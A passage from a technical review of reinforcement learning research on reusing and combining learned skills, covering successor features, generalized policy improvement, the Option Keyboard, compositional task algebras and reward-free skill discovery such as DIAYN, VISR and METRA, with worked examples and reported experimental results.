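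Alegre and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After the agent had learned three policies, GPI could already reproduce every policy in the full coverage set. In a four-room world, the agent kept improving with each new policy. The agent with independent policies did poorly there, which they attribute to discounting, since its guarantee is for undiscounted totals. On a simulated arm with four targets, optimistic linear support solved the problem after five policies. Two other agents, one trained on random preferences and the other on worst-case preferences, still fell slightly short after about three times as many rounds.

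### Preparing for the worst case

*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents the worst-case method. The agent starts with a policy for random weights. It then finds the weights under which its best stored policy does worst, trains a new policy for those weights, and repeats. It stops when the new policy does no better under those weights than the policies it already has. Finding the worst weights is a convex problem that standard solvers handle easily, so training the policies takes nearly all of the computation. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value strictly improves with every policy the agent adds.

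Zahavy and colleagues allow negative weights, limiting only the length of the weight vector to 1. The worst case is then often one where every weight is negative. Suppose the features sort each step into one of four categories, and the weights are -0.5 for every category. Each step gives a reward of -0.5 whatever the agent does, so no library of policies can improve the result. They show that with $d$ categories, no set of policies can have a worst-case value above $-1/\sqrt{d}$, on a scale where a policy's successor features add up to 1.

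In the coffee-and-food problem, the method can go wrong for this reason. Suppose the agent starts with the coffee-only policy. The worst weights for that policy are a pure dislike of coffee, so the agent learns the food-only policy next. The worst weights for the pair are -0.8 for coffee and -0.6 for food, at which both policies score -24. The best response is to go to Middle and take the 29 coffee, which scores -23.2. In the next round, the agent adds a policy that takes the 39 food from Middle, and then it stops. It has learned two extra policies for somebody who dislikes both coffee and food, but it still has no policy that collects the mixed bundle.

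The result depends on which weights are allowed. If they must be non-negative and add up to 1, the same method finds the mixed bundle in its third round and finishes with the complete coverage set. Even with this restriction, it can stop too early. In Deep Sea Treasure, it learned nothing more once it had solved the task with the lowest achievable value. The method targets only the worst preference vector, so it stops improving once the agent does as well as possible there, even if the agent could do better on others.

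Worst-case training seems to be a good way to pick the first few policies. Zahavy and colleagues measured its average performance over 500 random reward vectors on a grid, although it isn't designed to maximize the average. It needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler methods needed seven and nine. One trained on a single feature at a time and the other on random weights. In Alegre and colleagues' four-room test, the worst-case library was the best of those compared for the first five rounds, then stopped improving. Alver and Precup found the method less reliable on their grid, where the finished library depended on the random weights it started from and often left some tasks uncovered.

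### One network instead of a list

All of these methods produce a list of separate policies. A universal value function approximator instead covers many tasks with a single network, so nobody has to decide how many policies to keep. It was one of the models that Tomov and colleagues compared with people's choices.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained such a network to estimate the value of any state for any goal. In one version, they factored known values into one vector per state and one per goal, then trained the network to produce these vectors so that it could also estimate values for goals it had never seen. If the goal is a preference vector $w$, the network learns $Q(s, a, w)$, the value of acting optimally for $w$.

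The network estimates the values for preferences it hasn't trained on. Suppose it has learned the exact values in the coffee-and-food problem for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and interpolates linearly between them. For the weights (0.5, 0.5), it estimates 30 for Up, 20 for Down and 34 for Middle, when the true values are 25, 20 and 28. The agent goes to Middle, takes the mixed bundle and gets the best possible result, even though GPI missed the bundle with the same two training tasks.

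However, this is luck. If we remove the mixed bundle, the values at S for (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't change, so the network still sends the agent to Middle. The agent then gets 19.5, whereas the food-only policy would have gotten 20 and GPI 25. A universal value function has no guarantee like GPI's.

### Separating the policy from the preferences

In $Q(s, a, w)$, the vector $w$ does two jobs. It says how to score outcomes, and it also selects the policy whose outcomes the network should predict. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, give each job its own input:

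$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z) \cdot w$$

Here $z$ selects the policy that is best for the preferences $z$, and the network predicts that policy's successor features. The agent can then score those features with any preferences $w$. For example, it can estimate how much the policy for pure coffee lovers is worth to somebody who mostly wants food.

For a new preference vector $w$, the agent picks a set of values of $z$ and runs GPI over the corresponding policies. If the set contains only $z = w$, the agent behaves like one with a universal value function. If the set contains the training tasks instead, the agent does ordinary GPI with a stored library. The set can also include both, or any other values of $z$.

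If the reward is a weighted sum and $\psi$ is right, $w$ can safely be set outside the training range, even to negative weights. Doing the same with $z$ is risky, because the network has to predict the behaviour of a policy it may not have been trained on. The totals it has to predict can also jump. In the coffee-and-food problem, the best policy's totals go from (0, 40) to (28, 28) as the weight on coffee passes 0.3, and a network whose output changes smoothly will blend the two.

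The agent can reduce this risk by training on many values of $z$. Off-policy learning lets it use the same experience for any $z$, including preferences that have never been its task. Borsa and colleagues demonstrate this with a traveller in a new city. One place serves excellent coffee and no food, and another serves excellent food and no coffee. Five more places offer both in different proportions, but searching for them carries a small penalty. The agent trained on only two tasks, one rewarding only coffee and the other only food. GPI with the two resulting policies never searches, because both policies would still go to the coffee place or the food place afterwards. The network of universal successor features, trained on random values of $z$, quickly came close to the best result on the test tasks.

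The methods ranked differently in a larger test, in a 3D room like the one in Barreto and colleagues' 2018 experiments. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one of the four types of object. On new tasks, GPI over the four training policies did better than using $z = w$ alone. Adding $z = w$ to the four sometimes made the agent worse, especially when some objects had negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think this was probably because the network's predictions for the new $z$ were unreliable. When they trained on a wider spread of $z$, using $z = w$ alone did almost as well as GPI.

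Even with a single network, somebody therefore still has to decide which values of $z$ to train on and which to compare when a new task arrives. Alegre and colleagues suggest combining universal successor features with optimistic linear support, which would choose training tasks on which learned policies tie for the best value.

### Multi-objective learning without a fixed list of features

The methods so far use the objectives as the features, so adding an objective means relearning the successor features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts from forward-backward representations, a method that learns its own features. This method trains a family of policies for many rewards and selects one with a task vector $z$. To compute $z$ for a new reward, the agent takes a sample of past steps, multiplies each step's reward by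 a learned description of the state, and averages the results.

The standard version did poorly on multi-objective tasks. It trains on random values of $z$, and Chen and colleagues suspect that most of these have little to do with any trade-off a user might want. They instead calculate $z$ from small random batches of past steps, which scatters the values around the relevant region. Calculating $z$ exactly from the users' preferences would give too narrow a range. With two objectives, every such $z$ lies on one plane in a space that may have many more dimensions, and early in training it is likely to be the wrong plane. They also add a training signal from the observed rewards, so their agent sees rewards while it learns, despite the paper's title.

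Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running robots with two to five objectives, giving each method three million steps. Theirs matched or beat all the others on average reward across preferences, and it beat each of them on more than half of the individual preferences. They had to extend Alegre and colleagues' method to continuous control themselves, so the comparison may not show that method at its best.

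In another test, the agent trained on only a few preference vectors, one for each objective alone and one that weighted them all equally. Its performance barely dropped, while the two strongest competitors got noticeably worse. An agent trained on a hopping robot with two objectives also transferred to versions with three and four without retraining, because adding an objective changes the reward and the agent can calculate a new $z$ for the new reward. An agent with a coverage set for two objectives would have no predictions about the third.

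Unlike optimistic linear support, this method has no test for whether the library is complete. Chen and colleagues say its main limitation is exploration, particularly where rewards are rare, because the agent can only learn policies for parts of the environment it has reached.

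## Mixing stored skills into new behaviour, 2018 to 2026

An agent with a coverage set can handle any fixed preference vector in its range, but some tasks need preferences that change over time. Suppose an agent gains 1 for each unit of sugar it eats while its store is below five units, and loses 1 for each unit after that. With a fixed weight of 1 on sugar, it eats past the limit, and with a fixed weight of -1, it never starts. It should use the positive weight until it reaches the limit, then switch to the negative one. A designer could add a feature for "sugar eaten below five units", but would need a new one if the limit moved to ten.

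In *The Option Keyboard* (2021), Barreto, Borsa and colleagues solve this with a second learner that changes the preference vector while the agent acts. They first presented the method in 2019.

### Keys, chords and a player

The name "Option Keyboard" comes from Richard Sutton, who compared an agent's choices to playing a piano. In this comparison, an ordinary agent plays one key at a time, and each note lasts one beat. On the Option Keyboard, each key is a stored skill that can last many beats, and a preference vector that mixes several skills is a chord.

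The second learner, the player, picks a preference vector, and GPI turns that vector into actions until the behaviour ends. The player then receives the discounted reward collected along the way and picks another vector. Because the vectors serve as the player's actions, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the player. It learns from the task's real reward, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features.

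The agent has an extra action that ends the current behaviour. The reward features assign a value to stopping, and they can depend on everything since the behaviour began. In one experiment, the feature for a nutrient equals the amount the agent gains when it eats. After the first meal, the feature is -1 at every step unless the agent stops. This feature needs the history because the agent's position isn't enough to determine whether it has eaten. Barreto and colleagues prove that features of this kind can represent every option with a deterministic stopping rule.

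Each stored policy needs a separate set of predictions for each feature, so with one policy per feature, two features require four sets and ten require a hundred.

In the coffee-and-food problem, GPI with the coffee-only and food-only policies does not find the mixed bundle when the vector is fixed at (1, 1), but it does when the vector can change. The table gives the higher of the two stored policies' expected values at each exit under different vectors.

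| Vector the player picks at S | Up | Down | Middle | Where GPI goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50 | 40 | 39 | Up |
| (1, 0) | 30 | 0 | 29 | Up |
| (0, 1) | 30 | 40 | 39 | Down |
| (-1, -1) | -30 | -40 | -29 | Middle |

A player that picks (-1, -1) at S and (1, 1) at the next fork gets the mixed bundle. The stored predictions give no reason to go to Middle, so the player has to discover this sequence by trial and error. It works only because the agent acts for one step as if it disliked both coffee and food. The player's vectors are therefore a means of steering the agent and would be misleading as a description of the user's wishes.

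### Foraging and a four-legged robot

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard on a 12 × 12 grid with two nutrients and three types of food, one for each nutrient and one that contained both. The agent's store of each nutrient fell a little at every step, and the value of eating more depended on how much it already had. The player could choose among eight vectors whose weights were each -1, 0 or 1. The researchers trained one keyboard and reused it while they changed the levels at which each nutrient was good or bad.

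In one scenario, both nutrients became harmful above a limit. A player with only the two original skills did very poorly, because both skills collect food and it could not stop collecting. Adding a single vector with a negative weight improved its results considerably, to about the level of a Q-learning agent with no stored skills. In the other scenarios, the player with all eight vectors matched or beat the Q-learning agent. The keyboard took 5 million steps to train, though the researchers thought less than a tenth of that would have been enough.

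The other test used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. It earned a reward only when it reached a target, which then moved somewhere else. The researchers trained three skills, each of which moved the robot in one direction (0, 120 or 240 degrees) for eight time steps. The speed in any direction is a weighted sum of the speeds along two axes, so the agent needed only two predictions per skill, and the player could ask for any direction.

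An agent that controlled the joints directly struggled because it needed a long sequence of lucky actions to get any reward. Choosing among the three trained directions made learning clearly faster, even counting the time spent training them. Allowing directions in between improved performance significantly. With more directions to choose from, the player took longer to learn but did better in the end.

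When the player asked for a direction far from all three of the robot's skills, GPI often chose joint movements that none of the three would have made. Barreto and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which adds up the skills' values without working out what each skill would earn under the new mixture. With this rule, the robot made less progress in the requested directions. GPI doesn't guarantee a straight path either, but the player can correct a drift by asking for a different direction.

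### Learned features and a smaller library

The researchers designed the features for both earlier experiments. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023), Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues used a neural network to learn the features and the preference vectors. The network trained on camera images from a 3D playroom, with 8 tasks of finding an object and 24 of placing one object near another.

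The network predicts each feature total as probabilities over a fixed set of values, instead of as a single number, to keep learning stable while the features are still changing. If the fixed values are whole numbers and the total is 2.3, the training target is a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 3. Networks that predicted single numbers didn't learn the placing tasks within the training budget.

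The player makes a yes-or-no choice for each training task and adds up the learned preference vectors of the tasks it chose. These vectors all pointed in similar directions, so a player that could pick any vector would often pick one far from those the network had trained on, where GPI is less reliable.

Each new task combined several placing tasks and gave a reward only after the agent had finished them all. When there were three to finish, the agent using the keyboard needed over 100 million fewer frames of experience than agents that carried over ordinary policies, though those agents had caught up by 500 million frames. No method did well when there were four. The player picked a new vector at every step, so the agent never used the keyboard's ability to hold a chord.

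In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) ask which skills a keyboard needs. Their method starts with one stored policy and trains a player for many preference vectors. It then checks whether any single action would earn more reward than the player's behaviour. If the player has finished learning, the keyboard can't produce such an action, so the method trains a new policy for a preference vector where this happens. It only has to check the preference vectors at which known policies tie for the best value, as in optimistic linear support.

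Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every weighted sum with non-negative weights, and that it stores no more policies than a coverage set. It may store far fewer. The coverage set for the coffee-and-food problem has three policies, but a keyboard needs just the coffee-only policy. With that policy stored, the agent goes Up for the vector (1, 0), Down for (0, 1) and to Middle for (-1, -1). At the next fork it can compare the bundles directly.

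The agent must also train the player, so the experiments gave the keyboard half the usual budget for training stored policies. In Minecart, a standard problem with three objectives, the keyboard still came close to the best possible performance with two or three policies, and it beat optimistic linear support. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, its lead grew as the number of target locations rose from two to eight. Choosing training tasks carefully mattered less with more targets, because the extra features let the keyboard produce more behaviours from the same policies.

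The keyboard can also produce the best behaviour for some rewards that are not weighted sums, provided that in every state some policy in the coverage set would take the best action. On a grid where the agent had to collect all items of one type before the other, a player learned faster with Alegre and colleagues' policies than with Alver and Precup's independent policies, though it succeeded with both. A DQN agent failed, but DQN had done well on a similar task in Alver and Precup's experiments, so the comparison with DQN may depend on the training budget.

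*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) derives the keyboard's skills from the successor representation, so nobody has to design them by hand.

### Exact combination of soft values

An option keyboard needs a trained player, a policy that chooses how to combine its skills, to make the best use of them. For some families of tasks, a formula gives the best combined behaviour with no further training.

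One such formula comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The best achievable value of a state, called its soft value, is then

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)$$

If two actions are both worth 5 and $\tau$ is 1, the state is worth $5 + \log 2$, or about 5.69. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary value of the best action.

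Now suppose that the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, and every episode ends at one of several goals. Let $Z(s) = \exp(V(s)/\tau)$, and let $s'_a$ be the state that action $a$ leads to. Then

$$Z(s) = \sum_a \exp\left(r(s,a)/\tau\right) Z(s'_a)$$

This equation is linear in $Z$. If tasks A and B have the same step rewards and differ only in what the goals pay, adding their $Z$ values solves a combined task C:

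$$V_C(s) = \tau \log\left[\exp\left(V_A(s)/\tau\right) + \exp\left(V_B(s)/\tau\right)\right]$$

For example, let $\tau = 1$ and give the agent two exits, where the left one is free to reach and the right one costs 1. Task A pays 2 at the left exit and 0 at the right, and task B does the reverse. The soft values are

$$V_A = \log(e^2 + e^{-1}) \approx 2.05, \qquad V_B = \log(e^0 + e^1) \approx 1.31$$

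The formula gives $V_C = \log(e^{2.05} + e^{1.31}) \approx 2.44$. Solving task C directly gives the same answer. Each exit gives a reward of $\log(e^2 + e^0) \approx 2.13$, so the state's value is $\log(e^{2.13} + e^{1.13}) \approx 2.44$.

Task C is roughly "reach either exit". In the limit of zero temperature, the reward at each exit is exactly 2, and the formula gives the larger of the two values. Here these are 2 and 1, so the combined value is 2.

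The formula fails if any one of its conditions is not met. If the step rewards differed, the two tasks would multiply $Z$ by different factors. Discounting would raise $Z$ to the power $\gamma$, and random transitions would put an average inside the exponential. Barreto and colleagues credit Todorov with showing in 2009 that optimal skills can combine exactly in a related class of problems. They credit van Niekerk and colleagues with a 2019 version for entropy-regularised shortest-path problems.

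The exponentials can have weights, but these work differently from the weights in a preference vector. Doubling a task's weight adds $\tau \log 2$ to its goal rewards instead of doubling them. The weights also can't be negative, so they can't represent a dislike.

### Tasks joined by AND, OR and NOT

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) combines tasks with logical operators. OR gives each goal the higher of its two rewards, AND gives it the lower, and NOT swaps good and bad goals. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) sets out the conditions for this algebra: deterministic dynamics, no discounting, episodes that end at a goal, the same step rewards in every task, and only two possible rewards at the goals.

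To mix stored skills, the agent has to store a separate value for going to each goal from each state, rather than one value per state. Suppose there are four cafes, each step gives a reward of -0.1, and the agent gets 1 at a good cafe and 0 at a bad one.

| What the cafe has | Steps away | Coffee task | Food task | Coffee AND food | Coffee AND NOT food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0.8 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
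| Food | 3 | -0.3 | 0.7 | -0.3 | -0.3 |
| Both | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 |

For "coffee AND food", the agent takes the lower of the two task values in each row, then goes to the cafe with the highest result. That cafe has both coffee and food, and its value is 0.5. If the agent had stored only the best value for each task, 0.8 and 0.7, it would have taken the lower one and overestimated the combined task's value as 0.7.

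For NOT, the agent also needs the values for a task in which every cafe is good and one in which every cafe is bad. It adds these two values and subtracts the value for the original task. For the cafe with both, the value of "NOT food" is 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.5.

Together with those two reference tasks, the coffee and food tasks are enough to build all 16 tasks possible with four cafes. With eight goals, three well-chosen tasks would be enough to build all 256.

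GPI can't express a strict AND in this way. If the features are all 0 or 1 and the weights are positive, each feature adds some reward on its own, and a combination gives more. Barreto and colleagues describe this as between AND and OR. But the Boolean algebra can't represent one cafe having slightly better coffee than another, or different rewards for things the agent picks up on the way.

### When every member of a team recombines its skills

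In a team, each agent's environment includes its teammates, which may also be changing their behaviour. Zhao and Li (2026) show in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that GPI's guarantee can fail when each agent applies GPI separately.

One example has two agents and two rounds. In each round, each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team moves to one state if the agents' first-round choices match and to another if they differ. Each agent's reward depends only on its own choice and the state. In the best stored policy, agent 1 starts with 0 and agent 2 with 1, and the team earns 287.

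Agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will stick to 0. It predicts that it will earn a total of 175 if it switches to 0 and 153 if it stays with 1, so it switches. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will stick to 1. It predicts that it will earn a total of 134 if it chooses 0 and 84 if it chooses 1, so it chooses 0. Because both agents choose 0, the team ends up in a state that agent 1 didn't expect. Agent 2 gets its 175, but agent 1 gets only 93. The team earns 268, 19 less than if it had followed the stored policy.

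Zhao and Li say such a team does worse than every policy in its library. In this example it does worse than only the best policy, since the other earns 213, but that still breaks the guarantee.

A single controller that applied GPI to both agents' choices together would earn 321, the best possible total. This quickly becomes impractical as agents are added, because ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. The whole team could instead switch to one stored joint policy. Every prediction would then stay accurate, and the team would do at least as well as its best stored policy. However, this method can't give the agents a combination of goals that no stored joint policy contains.

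Zhao and Li propose a network that predicts each agent's successor features from its own policy and its teammates' preference vectors. A learned selector then picks a stored policy for each agent, based on the state of the whole team. They tested it with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid. In one setting, both agents wanted the same area and always collided if they headed for the same cell. Separate GPI earned 7.07, switching together earned 31.24, and the selector earned 31.18. With no collisions, separate GPI earned 38.77, switching together earned 31.52, and the selector earned 38.44.

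The selector averaged 34.70 over eight settings, compared with about 28 for each of the two fixed rules. It scored slightly below the better of the two in seven of the eight settings, by at most 0.44, although Zhao and Li say that it matches or exceeds every fixed rule. Its advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which rule suits the task. The test also makes outdated predictions look more harmful than they are, because even accurate predictions would have left out the collision penalty, which wasn't one of the reward features.

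### Written procedures for language-model agents

Agents built on language models also keep skill libraries, but their skills are written procedures. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed library. Each skill has a name, a short description and full instructions, which may be advice in plain text or a sequence of actions to run. The model receives the names and descriptions, and loads a skill's instructions only when it calls that skill.

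Calling a relevant skill often makes no difference. In paired runs with and without the skill library, the library improved the outcome in about 14% of cases and worsened it in about 8%. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to decide when to call a skill and when to continue without one. They run the rest of a task twice from the same point, once with the skill and once without. The model then learns to favour the run that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did.

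On simulated household tasks, giving an untrained model the skills lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. After training, its success rate was 7.8 points higher than without skills, and it called them 0.44 times per task instead of 2.55. On another benchmark, which required using software functions, training raised both the success rate and the number of skill calls, so the model hadn't simply learned to avoid skills.

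*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds to its skill library after each robot task by writing up what it learned as text and code. It can choose up to three of these skills for a later task. The model doesn't change. On ten simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35.9 minutes with the skills and 94.5 without. Skills written for a different task were less reliable. They raised Sol's first-attempt success rate from 30% to 44% but lowered that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 60% to 56%, although Opus 5 finished sooner.

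Both systems take a description of the task in words instead of a preference vector. Words can express far more than a weighted sum can, but the skills come without predicted feature totals, so the agent can't recalculate a skill's value for a user with different priorities and has no guarantee like GPI's. Chen and colleagues' training also builds a preference for short runs into the model. A user can ask for slower, more careful work but can't set the weight on speed to zero. Removing that preference reliably would probably take new comparisons and more training.

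## Learning skills before any reward is given, 2018 to 2026

Most of the skill libraries described so far began with rewards that people chose, such as one for coffee or one for reaching a hallway. An agent can instead act for a long time without outside reward, generating its own rewards. It receives the reward for a real task later and must then work out how to use what it has learned.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

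In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) count an agent's skills by where they end. If an agent has three skills, and one always ends in the kitchen while the other two always end in the garden, it has in effect only two skills.

Mutual information turns this into a number. Let $Z$ be a skill picked at random and $S$ the state where it ends. Then

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

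Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the skill, the average of $-\log p(z)$, which measures an observer's uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state. $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the agent picks each skill a third of the time, the initial uncertainty is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Seeing the kitchen removes all of it, but seeing the garden leaves two equally likely skills, so 0.46 remains on average. The mutual information is the difference, 0.64. Its maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, where 2 is the number of different outcomes, and the agent reaches it by going to the kitchen half the time.

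To calculate this directly, the agent would need $p(z \mid s)$, the true probability of each skill given the state. It trains a classifier instead, called a discriminator, which gives an estimate $q(z \mid s)$. Substituting the estimate can only lower the result:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the estimated ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. By raising the right-hand side, the agent therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. The discriminator does this by learning to recognise skills, and the skills do it by maximising the reward

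$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, the intrinsic reward for a state is $\log 0.9 - \log 0.25 \approx 1.28$ if the discriminator gives the current skill a probability of 0.9. The reward is 0 if it gives all four skills equal probability, and -3.22 if it gives the current skill a probability of 0.01.

Gregor and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent got a random push after a fifth of its steps. The agent had 30 skills and received the reward when a skill ended. Different skills came to take the agent to different small areas of the grid.

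Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the idea work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, scores every state, which gives the agent far more feedback than a single score at the end. It also picks all skills equally often. Variational Intrinsic Control can learn how often to pick each skill, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon picked only a handful, because it picked the most distinctive skills more often and only those got enough practice to improve.

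DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. With $A$ for the action, the full objective is

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The third term on the left removes credit for actions that identify the skill without affecting the world, such as gripping a cup harder when the cup doesn't move. The last term on the right rewards randomness. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only if it keeps well away from the other skills, because otherwise a random step might take it where another skill usually goes.

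A simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line. DIAYN found several different solutions to two simple control problems, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, without receiving either task's reward.

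### Different, but hardly so

Mutual information does not measure how different two skills are. In a corridor 100 metres long, one agent might learn to stand at two spots a centimetre apart, one for each skill, while another learns to stand at opposite ends. If the discriminator can measure position precisely, it identifies the skill every time in both cases, so both agents earn the same reward of $\log 2$ per step.

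Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the optimal DIAYN skills on a grid when the bonus for randomness is left out. The skills divide the cells evenly, and each skill visits all the cells in its share equally often. With two skills, one can cover the top half and the other the bottom half. Together they cover the grid, but neither does anything a user would be likely to ask for, such as going to a particular cell and staying there.

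The reward can also discourage exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that the reward is low in a new state because the discriminator has not yet learned to connect that state with the skill that found it. An agent that receives 1.28 per step in a familiar room might receive 0 in a new one until the discriminator learns this connection. Random events cause a separate problem for a second version of Variational Intrinsic Control, which has no explicit skill codes. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that these events bias the reward, so the agent learns worse skills than it could have.

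### Turning the skill code into a preference vector

DIAYN learns a discrete set of skills, which doesn't help the agent produce a behavior between two of them when a new task calls for one. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with VISR, a method that uses a preference vector as the code that selects a skill.

The change is in the form of the discriminator. VISR gives every state a feature vector $\phi(s)$ of length 1, draws a code $w$ of length 1 at random, and requires that, apart from a constant,

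$$\log q(w \mid s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$$

The reward for being recognisable is then a weighted sum of features, with the code as the weights. The discriminator learns these features as it learns to recognise skills, and the agent learns universal successor features for the skills, so a designer doesn't have to supply either.

When the agent receives a task's reward, it uses regression to find weights that predict the reward from the features. Suppose a place with features (1, 0) gives a reward of 3, and a place with features (0, 1) gives a reward of 4. The fitted weights are (3, 4), which become (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. These scaled weights are also the code of the skill to run. The agent then samples a few similar codes and applies generalized policy improvement (GPI) to the original skill and the skills with those codes.

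Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent played each game for 250 million steps without seeing the score, then for 100,000 steps with it. The figures below are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 100.

| Method | Median score | Mean score | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISR with GPI | 8.99 | 109.16 | 12 |
| VISR without GPI | 6.81 | 102.31 | 11 |
| Successor features over random features, with GPI | 3.60 | 40.01 | 10 |
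| DIAYN with 5 skills | 1.55 | 16.65 | 6 |
| DIAYN with 50 skills | -2.53 | -24.13 | 0 |

These were strong results for 2019, but the mean is misleading because a few very high scores pull it up. On half the games, VISR got less than a tenth of the way from random to human play. DQN reached about the same median (8.61) after 10 million steps with the score visible. Whether VISR counts as efficient depends on the resources needed for its 250 million steps without a score.

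The experiment gives clearer support for regression as a way to find the right skill. Hansen and colleagues ran 50 episodes with random codes, stopping early if they reached 100,000 steps. They then either kept the code from the best episode or used regression to fit weights to all the data. Regression gave a median of 8.99, compared with 3.45 for keeping the best code. It did better on 41 games and tied on one according to the paper's text, though according to a figure caption it did better on all but two.

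VISR learned only five features per game, and a game's score may not be a weighted sum of them. Hansen and colleagues argue that useful rewards tend to depend on things the agent can control, and that the discriminator picks these out. VISR also explored less than curiosity-driven agents, and Hansen and colleagues suggest rewarding skills for being far apart as well as distinguishable.

### Rewarding distance

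*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states in time, as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This works even when the agent sees only camera images, where the difference in pixels is a poor measure of how far apart two places are.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions, one of states paired with the skills that reached them and one of states paired with skills at random. METRA replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance grows as the skills move apart. A standard result lets the agent calculate it by searching for a scoring function $f$:

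$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{p(s,z)}\left[f(s,z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p(s)p(z)}\left[f(s,z)\right]$$

where $f$ can't change faster than the distance does. Park and colleagues choose $f(s,z) = \phi(s) \cdot z$, where $\phi$ now maps each state to a point in a learned space and $z$ is a direction in that space. They look only at the last state $s_T$ of an episode. If the directions average to zero, the second term disappears, which leaves the average of $\phi(s_T) \cdot z$. The starting point contributes nothing on average, since the agent picks $z$ independently of it, so this equals the average of

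$$\sum_t \left(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\right) \cdot z$$

Each term in the sum is the reward for one step and measures how far the agent moved in direction $z$. The agent learns $\phi$ at the same time, under the constraint that states one step apart are at most 1 apart in the learned space. Without this constraint, it could make the reward arbitrarily large by stretching the space.

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a 101-cell corridor with two skills, $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. If $\phi$ is the agent's position, a skill that moves one cell and stops collects 1, while a skill that walks to the end collects 50. The best skills therefore go to opposite ends.

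A robot has far more possible states than a two-dimensional space can represent, so the learned space leaves most of them out. It keeps the differences between states that are furthest apart in time. For a walking robot, these are usually differences in its position on the floor, because changing the pose of its legs takes much less time than crossing the room. Park and colleagues prove that, under several simplifying assumptions, a linear version of the method is equivalent to principal component analysis with distances measured in time. Principal component analysis is a standard way of summarising data by its directions of greatest spread.

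METRA can reach a goal without further training. If the agent is in state $s$ and wants to reach $g$, it runs the skill that points from one to the other:

$$z = \frac{\phi(g) - \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(g) - \phi(s) \rVert}$$

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Two had direct readings of their joints and position, and three saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. METRA was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around in varied ways from images alone. Methods that try to visit every state failed to cover the floor even with the ant, which had direct readings, because there were too many combinations of joint angles to try first. Several of these methods did reasonably well in a simulated kitchen.

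The walking tests mainly measured how much of the floor the robot covered, which suits a method that rewards travelling far. The tests on later tasks are more informative. Park and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them for a new reward. METRA's skills were the best or nearly the best on all five tasks. On five goal-reaching tasks, METRA did better than a leading method designed for such tasks.

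METRA has some built-in limitations. Its learned space gives the same distance in both directions, so if falling off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 50, the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart. The skills also move only in straight lines through the learned space, although those lines can be curves on the floor. The step reward is a weighted sum of changes in $\phi$, so $z$ is again a preference vector, but for a narrow family of rewards. It can represent a preference for travelling in some direction, but not for staying near the starting point. When METRA used a list of separate skills instead of continuous directions, it did learn to hold a pose and to do a backflip.

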